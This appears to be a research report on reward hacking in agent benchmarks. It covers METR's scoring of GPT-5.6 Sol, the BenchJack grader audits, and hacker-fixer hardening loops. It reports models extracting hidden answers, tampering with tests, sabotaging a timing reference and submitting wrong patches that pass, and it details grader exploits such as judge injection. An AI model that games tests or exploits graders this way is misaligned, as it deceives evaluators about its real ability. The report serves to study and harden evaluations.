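Once reviewers have identified the gamed runs, the evaluator can count them as failures, discard them or count them as successes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this choice changed a widely quoted measure of AI ability by a factor of more than 20.

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR estimates how long each task in its collection takes a skilled person, then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. A horizon of 11 hours refers to tasks that would take a skilled person 11 hours, not to how long the agent works.

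METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained attacks designed to reveal the hidden tests.

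| Treatment of gamed runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard rule is to count gamed runs as failures, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

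The estimates differ so much partly because few of the tasks are long. After METR (2026) enlarged the collection in January, it had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Only five would take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Changing the verdict on a few of those tasks can move the upper end of the curve a long way. Discarding the gamed runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which explains why the upper limit in the second row exceeds five years of full-time work.

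METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new tasks are part of the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. More long tasks should make the estimate depend less on a handful of runs, but the evaluator will still have to choose how to score gamed runs.

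### What each rule assumes

The difference between the rules is easier to see with an ordinary pass rate. Let h be the share of runs that passed honestly, g the share that passed by gaming, and u the share that failed, so that h + g + u = 1. The three rules then give these scores:

- Counting gamed runs as failures gives h.
- Discarding them gives h / (h + u).
- Counting them as successes gives h + g.

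To measure a model's honest ability, an evaluator has to estimate how many of the gamed tasks the model could have solved properly. Counting gamed runs as failures assumes it could have solved none of those tasks, and counting them as successes assumes it could have solved all of them. Discarding the runs assumes it would have solved the gamed tasks at the same rate as the others.

Two earlier results show how much this can matter: Jain's audit of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro in the open harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol's result in the sample that Luo and colleagues reviewed, with the model's two other unearned passes counted as failures.

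| | h | g | u | Failures | Discarded | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 32% | 55% | 13% | 32% | 71% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 68% | 2% | 30% | 94% | 98% |

For Opus 4.8, Jain's rerun without access to the fixes gave 73.0%, close to the figure from discarding passes that used a retrieved fix. That may be a coincidence, because the calculation keeps failed runs in which the agent had found the fix. Discarding those too would give between 75% and 95%, depending on how many runs used both the web and the git history. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding leaves almost no failed runs, so it gives 94% regardless of what the model could have done by itself.

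Discarding gamed runs is also likely to favour the model, because agents may cheat most on the hardest tasks, as Roth and colleagues found with their planted files. The remaining tasks are then easier than the original set. A model could even raise its score by cheating on every task it would probably fail, whether or not the cheating works.

Counting gamed runs as failures removes that advantage, and it is the natural choice if the score is meant to show how often a model completes a task within the rules. But it can badly underestimate what the model is able to do, as it does for Opus 4.8. That is a serious fault when testing whether a model is dangerous, because the model may have been able to do the task but taken an easier route.

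Counting a gamed run as a success makes sense only if the same method would work outside the test, as exploiting an unintended bug in ExploitGym would. A calculated flag is useless to an attacker, and copying a fix from a project's later commits doesn't help someone whose bug hasn't been fixed yet.

These difficulties don't apply to unearned passes that involve no gaming. Counting such a run as a failure corrects the grader's mistake and doesn't require guessing what the agent might have done instead.

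CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected runs when violations are rare, and adding a judge that automatically fails those runs when violations are common. This is sensible for an ordinary pass rate, because the three scores never differ by more than g. If 0.3% of runs passed by cheating, the choice of rule changes the score by at most 0.3 percentage points. Even rare violations need more care for a measure like the time horizon, which depends heavily on a few long tasks.

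CAISI wants the prompt to include whichever rule applies. The new CVE-Bench prompt states that the task will end and the attempt will count as a failure if an agent causes the required outcome without exploiting the assigned flaw. This informs agents of what the evaluator will accept and gives reviewers a definite rule to apply.

Evaluators can also publish h, g and u separately instead of a single score, so that readers can apply the rule that suits their purpose. Thaman similarly reports whether each run was correct separately from whether it involved an exploit, since an agent can cheat at one step and still produce a correct answer.

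## Attacking and repairing graders before release

Many of the faults described so far were discovered because a model happened to use them. CVE-Bench's builders, for example, noticed a faulty check because a weak model kept passing it. In adversarial auditing, before any model is ranked, someone tries to score highly without doing the tasks, and the builders repair any flaws the attempt exposes. Reviewing transcripts can't replace this, because a review finds a flaw only after an agent has exploited it.

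### How BenchJack audits a benchmark

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to automate such audits. It directs a coding agent, Claude Code in their tests, through three stages.

The agent first finds the official command for running the benchmark, the scoring code and the environment in which agents work. It then marks every point where something an agent controls, such as a file or a line of output, reaches the grader. It also lists all the tasks to record which ones each flaw affects.

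Next, the agent scans for flaws in eight classes and records each one's location and severity. Simple search programs can flag known danger signs, such as a command that executes text as code, but they miss many logic errors, so the agent also has to read the code.

In the last stage, the agent builds a working demonstration that runs the whole benchmark and scores as many points as possible. If the attack fails on some tasks, the agent revises it and tries again. The demonstration is the strongest evidence an audit produces, because a score is easier to check than a claimed flaw.

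| Flaw class | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Agent and grader share an environment | SkillsBench grades with test programs that the agent can replace |
| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena, a set of network-management tasks, has 5,000 questions and answers in its public code |
| Grader executes the agent's text | OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer, ran a setting from the agent's machine as code |
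| LLM judge open to instructions | WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, pastes the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it starts and ends |
| Weak string matching | On many WebArena tasks, one long answer containing "yes", "no" and every number up to 999 passes |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | On its impossible tasks, OSWorld gave the point to any agent whose last action was to declare failure |
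| Trust in output the agent can influence | For about 300 tasks, OSWorld takes the result it grades from a machine the agent controls |
| Excessive permissions | AgentBench runs its database tasks with administrator rights that they don't need |

Under BenchJack's rules, a fair attack must use the official entry point and an ordinary agent. It cannot change the benchmark's code before the run, rely on a mistake by the person running it, or recite memorised answers. The simulated agent can have no more tools than the benchmark's own example agents.

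In the WebArena demonstration, the program that stood in for the model also answered the grader's calls to its LLM judge, which a real model could not do. The result therefore overstates what a model could achieve, unless planted instructions would have led the judge to pass the same tasks. The MLE-bench attack downloaded the original competition data and rebuilt the hidden answers, although BenchJack's instructions forbid downloading files. A real agent could have done the same, because MLE-bench gives agents network access.

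### What the audit found

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. On the tenth, AgentBench, the attack worked only on the database questions.

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how far an agent could inflate its score. Most flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark, and one benchmark-wide flaw can be enough for a perfect score. On SWE-bench Verified, the configuration file described earlier was enough. The successful attacks most often exploited a shared environment or trust in output that the agent could influence. These attacks confirm the flaws they used, but the rest of the 219 were reported by a language model and could include false alarms.

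### Why most of the first repairs failed

A second coding agent then patched each benchmark, using the attack and the list of flaws. Nearly all the original attacks stopped working. But when Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack again on the patched versions, it found new attacks, and only four of the ten patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. WebArena was one of the four, and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. The table gives the counts for the other eight.

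| Benchmark | Tasks | Hacked before the patch | Hacked by the new attack | What the new attack relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 369 | 369 | 29 | Declaring failure on impossible tasks after a few idle steps |
| AgentBench | 903 | 300 | 135 | Checks that run in the agent's own container |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 731 | 171 | Submitted code that changes test results |
| NetArena | 5,030 | 5,000 | 3,487 | Submitted code that runs inside the grader's process |
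| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 500 | 400 | Submitted code that changes test results |
| SkillsBench | 88 | 79 | 79 | Grading in the agent's container |
| MLE-bench | 75 | 74 | 74 | Original competition data available online |
| FrontierSWE | 17 | 17 | 17 | Grading in the agent's container |

AgentBench shows that the first column is only a minimum. The new attack's 135 successes were all on operating-system tasks, which the original attack had not hacked. The weakness probably predates the patch, in which case at least 435 of the 903 tasks (48%) were hackable before it, rather than 300 (33%).

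Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four benchmarks that had improved most. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks in each were still hackable, and BenchJack could no longer hack any in OSWorld or WebArena. These benchmarks already had features such as stronger isolation, fixed scoring rules and structured output. Wang and colleagues conclude that when the agent and grader share an environment, the trust boundary is in the wrong place and patching the code cannot move it. In FrontierSWE, for example, the repair was a protective script that ran in the same container the agent had controlled, so the agent could prepare the container in advance to defeat the script.

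The zeros for OSWorld and WebArena call for some caution, because the repair loop has an attacker and a defender but never checks whether honest solutions still pass. One OSWorld repair automatically gives a score of zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the agent's machine, which prevents hacking but also makes those tasks impossible to solve.

### Adding an agent that solves the task honestly

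Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, add the missing check. Before the loop starts, an agent called the solver gets up to four attempts at the original task, and the researchers drop any task it can't solve. Each round then has three steps:

1. A hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task. It has up to three attempts and can read summaries of those that failed. If all three fail, the loop ends and the task counts as robust against that hacker.
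2. A fixer studies the successful attack and edits a copy of the grader to block it. If it decides that the hacker actually solved the task, it leaves the grader alone.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly under the edited grader. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and gives the fixer the record of the failure.

Two additions help the loop find more flaws. The hacker can read the grader's code, which agents in a normal evaluation often can't do. Fixers working on different tasks also share repairs to common code, so they don't each have to rediscover the same flaw.

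On one KernelBench task, reading the code helped a hacker find a trick that none of 49 attempts without access to the code found. The grader calculates a speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by that of the agent's program. The hacker slowed down the reference instead of speeding up its own program, and the grader reported a speedup of about 94,000 times.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the repaired graders against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some tests, they described a publicly known attack for the model to carry out, and in others it had to find its own.

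| Share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts that passed | KernelBench, original | KernelBench, repaired | Terminal-Bench, original | Terminal-Bench, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks it found itself | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The success rate of Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks on KernelBench also fell, from 61% to 0%. All the KernelBench figures come from one matrix-multiplication task, though this is less of a limitation because the tasks share a grader. A more serious limitation is that the attackers wrote their programs once, without seeing the grader or getting any feedback, and the researchers rescored the same programs after each repair. This is a fair test of a single evaluation run, but not of reinforcement learning, where a model gets a reward after every attempt and can gradually adapt to the repaired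 grader.

The 98% for honest KernelBench solutions also leaves out a failure. To save time, Zhong and colleagues used the fixed reference solution in place of a solver on this benchmark. The task's instructions demonstrate the standard method for loading custom GPU code, but the reference never uses it. The fixers blocked that method along with the attacks, and the loop's final grader rejected every honest solution by both test models. An edit made after the loop ended removed the excessive restrictions and restored the honest pass rate without letting any of the test attacks through.

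A low attack success rate means little without the pass rate for honest solutions, because a grader that rejects everything also blocks every attack. After round 5, none of Gemini's own attacks succeeded against the KernelBench grader, but none of Gemini's honest solutions passed either. Once the excessive restrictions were removed from that version, 61% of the attacks succeeded.

The results on Terminal-Bench's 77 tasks are less impressive. People devised the known attacks, and the most effective one, which leaves a program running in the background until grading starts, still worked in 73% of attempts after the repairs. The honest pass rate fell by 11 percentage points even though a solver had checked every repair. In one task, which involves fixing a statistical program, the new tests accepted only a particular formula and rejected valid variations. Some of the lost passes may have been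 wrong solutions that the original grader accepted, so 11 points is probably an upper estimate of the new false fails.

### Separating the grader before the attacks begin

In October 2026, the same six researchers and others improved the method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). They start by moving the grader to a separate sandbox. Their software runs the reference solution, records which files it changes, and copies only the files at those locations from an agent's environment for grading. The loop can then change both the grader and the list of files copied to it.

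Each repair now has to pass three tests. A reviewer checks that it hasn't changed what the task requires, the repaired grader has to accept a collection of known honest solutions, and a solver has to complete the task without hints. The known solutions cover approaches that the solver might not use, but a new attempt can still reveal a problem that they miss. On one task, the repaired grader accepted all 11 known solutions, but the repair had left out a file that a new, equally valid solution needed.

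GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than GPT-5.6 Sol, hardened 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in this way. The table shows the results of testing them with Claude Opus 5.

| Share of Opus 5's attempts that passed | Original | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| Attacks without hints | 70% | 30% | 12% |
| Publicly known attacks | 95% | 18% | 5% |
| Attacks by a model that could read the grader | 99% | 96% | 63% |

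Separation alone stopped most of the known attacks. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop without separation, known attacks still succeeded in 82% of attempts at the end. These results support the conclusion from BenchJack that a misplaced trust boundary needs redesign, and show that software can automate part of that redesign.

The last row is the most relevant for a sealed grader, which should withstand an agent that knows exactly how it works. Most attacks in that row still succeed. The figures are higher on the other benchmarks: 81% on KernelBench and 74% on SETA, a set of automatically generated terminal tasks. The weaker model's repairs hold up well against a stronger attacker mainly when the attacker knows less about the grader. Builders who publish their grading code can't count on this, because a model may find the code online or have seen it in training.

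Alternating between attacks and repairs was more effective than making one large repair. For a task that asks for a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, the repaired grader initially accepted the whole project folder, including tests the agent had altered. The fixer limited the submission to the one file that needed changing. The hacker then used code in that file to disable the function that compares results, and when the fixer replaced the function, the next attack overwrote the replacement. Further rounds dealt with fabricated answers, skipped tests and early exits. Opus 5 could read the final version's code but failed in all three of its attacks on it. It succeeded in all three against a version that the fixer had repaired only once, after collecting a set of attacks.

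### Why the published rates differ

Zhong and colleagues found that models could hack 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) in five collections of terminal tasks, including 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. BenchJack's attack, by contrast, worked on every Terminal-Bench task tested. The two audits measured different things. Zhong and colleagues gave three models only the task description, asked them to find shortcuts, and counted the tasks that at least one model hacked. BenchJack's auditor studied the evaluation code, found a flaw in the infrastructure the tasks share, and exploited it on all of them.

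Zeng and colleagues tested the effects of an attacker's skill and its knowledge of the grader separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked 37% of their 102 original Terminal-Bench tasks without seeing the grader and 95% when it could read the grader's code. Opus 5, a stronger model, hacked 87% without seeing the grader. A figure such as 16% therefore applies only to the attackers tested and the information they had, and newer models can make it out of date within months.

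Zeng and colleagues also report the earlier audit differently, with the same 3,632 successful attacks but 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860 (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Both papers report 238 hackable tasks in SETA, so the difference comes entirely from the Terminal-Bench family, where several collections share tasks. Different ways of matching the shared tasks may explain it, but neither count is a precise estimate until the researchers reconcile them.

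Results on SWE-bench Verified vary similarly. BenchJack could pass all 500 tasks by tampering with the results. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, instead looked for incorrect patches that pass the tests without tampering, which is a weakness in the tests themselves. Among 49 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22% and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 58%. Both models had seen part of the developers' fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32%.

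An audit can also mistake an honest solution for an attack. When Rajan asked Sonnet 5.5 for wrong patches without showing it the developers' fix, 31% of the patches that passed were that same fix. Rajan caught these by comparing each patch with the developers' fix and running both on the same inputs. A difference in behaviour doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, since a bug can have several valid fixes. A stricter count, limited to differences on inputs mentioned in the issue, put Sonnet 5.5's rate with the partial fix at 22%.

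### Flaws that affect training data

Rajan also checked how often models earn credit for wrong work when nobody asks them to cheat. The runs Rajan checked came from SWE-smith, a public collection that researchers used to train a coding model. The researchers kept a run only if its patch passed the tests, so any wrong patch that passed became a training example for the model.

Rajan examined 873 SWE-smith patches that differed from their reference fixes and found that 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on an input described in the issue. A language model judged about a third of those, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes, and the others to be harmless or unclear. One of the wrong patches checked for the exact value used in the test and handled only that case. In a newer training set from Nvidia, 2.3% of 384 patches were judged wrong using a similar method. No person labelled any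 of these cases, and a second model's review of the SWE-smith patches raised the possible rate of wrong fixes to 10.5%.

Possible and actual hacking differ widely on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Sonnet 5.5 could hack 8% of the benchmark's tasks, but Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches (0.9%) among 1,344 passing ones from leading models. That is a minimum, because Rajan counted only cases that survived several reviews. Rajan also cites TestJack, which writes new tests for each passing run and rejected 43.5% of the DeepSWE passes it examined. The two studies used different models and standards of proof, so the real rate is very uncertain.

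### What "no attack found" establishes

A failed attack shows that one attacker, with certain information and a limited number of attempts, failed to hack the grader. Zeng and colleagues report that 201 of the 295 tasks Opus 5 could originally hack survived three new attempts after hardening. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability a, a task survives all three with probability (1 − a)³, which is about 51% at a = 0.2. Many of the 201 tasks could therefore still be vulnerable. After three failures on a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on a is 63%.

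More attempts reduce this uncertainty but don't reveal attacks that the attacking model would never produce. Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacker from the same generation as the models under test is likely to find the same tricks. That is reasonable for a benchmark's first months, but the audit has to be repeated when stronger models appear.

Attacking a grader can also miss flaws. Rajan set an agent to attack Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks ask for scientific results such as fitted parameters, and its attacks failed on all 61 tasks that it finished. Rajan then took the correct outputs for 40 of the tasks and damaged them in known ways, such as adding noise, shuffling rows or removing values. Five graders accepted clearly wrong answers. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when other required values were missing. The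 agent had failed on four of these five tasks. It was looking for a shortcut to the whole task, whereas the damaged outputs directly tested what each grader ignored.

Extensive repair doesn't guarantee a sound grader either. Engineers spent 404 hours on SWE-bench Pro V2, according to Rajan, and Sonnet 5.5 still found a hack for 23 of 100 sampled tasks with one or two attempts at each. One hack was a security option that rejected only the two dangerous inputs used in the tests.

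### How repairs create false fails

In the earlier formula, a repair is meant to lower f, the share of non-solutions that pass, but it can also lower s, the share of real solutions that pass. The MLE-bench repair, a one-character change, did this by requiring a score above the gold-medal threshold instead of equal to or above it. In one competition the threshold was already the maximum score, so even a perfect score could not earn gold there. The attack's perfect submission got silver, which Wang and colleagues describe as the patch working correctly, but an honest perfect submission would get silver too.

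New tests written by a language model are particularly unreliable. Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches, then ran those tests on the developers' fix. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) rejected the correct fix, for reasons such as a wrong file path or a misunderstanding of what the function should do. An LLM judge did not reliably catch ineffective repairs. It reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of the repairs.

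The remedy is to run every new test on both the reference solution and the attack, and keep it only if the reference passes and the attack fails. Using this rule, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith. A test can satisfy the rule and still reject other valid solutions, as happened in the KernelBench loop, so builders also need a varied set of honest solutions to run each test on.

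That collection is hard to assemble for a benchmark like ExploitGym, which lacks reference exploits for some tasks. Its builders could still use successful exploits from earlier runs, after confirming that each relied on the assigned bug. For tasks that nobody has solved, they can't tell whether a stricter grader has made success impossible.

### A procedure for builders

Two checklists cover much of the preparation. Wang and colleagues turned their flaw classes into 30 yes-or-no questions about the grader's security. The older Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, also covers the tasks themselves. Besides outcome validity, it requires task validity, which means that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Together with the results above, they suggest the following order of work:

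1. Confirm that each task is possible and requires the intended ability. The reference solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail.
2. Move the grader out of the agent's environment, remove the answers, and copy across only the files that need grading.
3. Collect several different honest solutions to each task, including some that the benchmark's builders didn't write.
4. Damage the correct outputs in known ways and check that the grader rejects them.
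5. Attack the benchmark through its official entry point with the strongest available model. Let the model read the grader's code, and give it a list of known attacks. Confirm that each apparent success is not a correct solution.
6. Repair the flaws. Keep a repair only if it blocks the attack, accepts all the honest solutions, and lets a new agent solve the task without hints.
7. Attack the repaired version again, and continue until new attacks stop succeeding. If each repair only leads to another attack through the same shared environment or output, redesign that part.
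8. Publish the attacker's model, its access to the code and its number of attempts, along with the attack and honest pass rates before and after the repairs. Repeat the audit when a stronger model appears, and give the benchmark a new version number if the grader changes.
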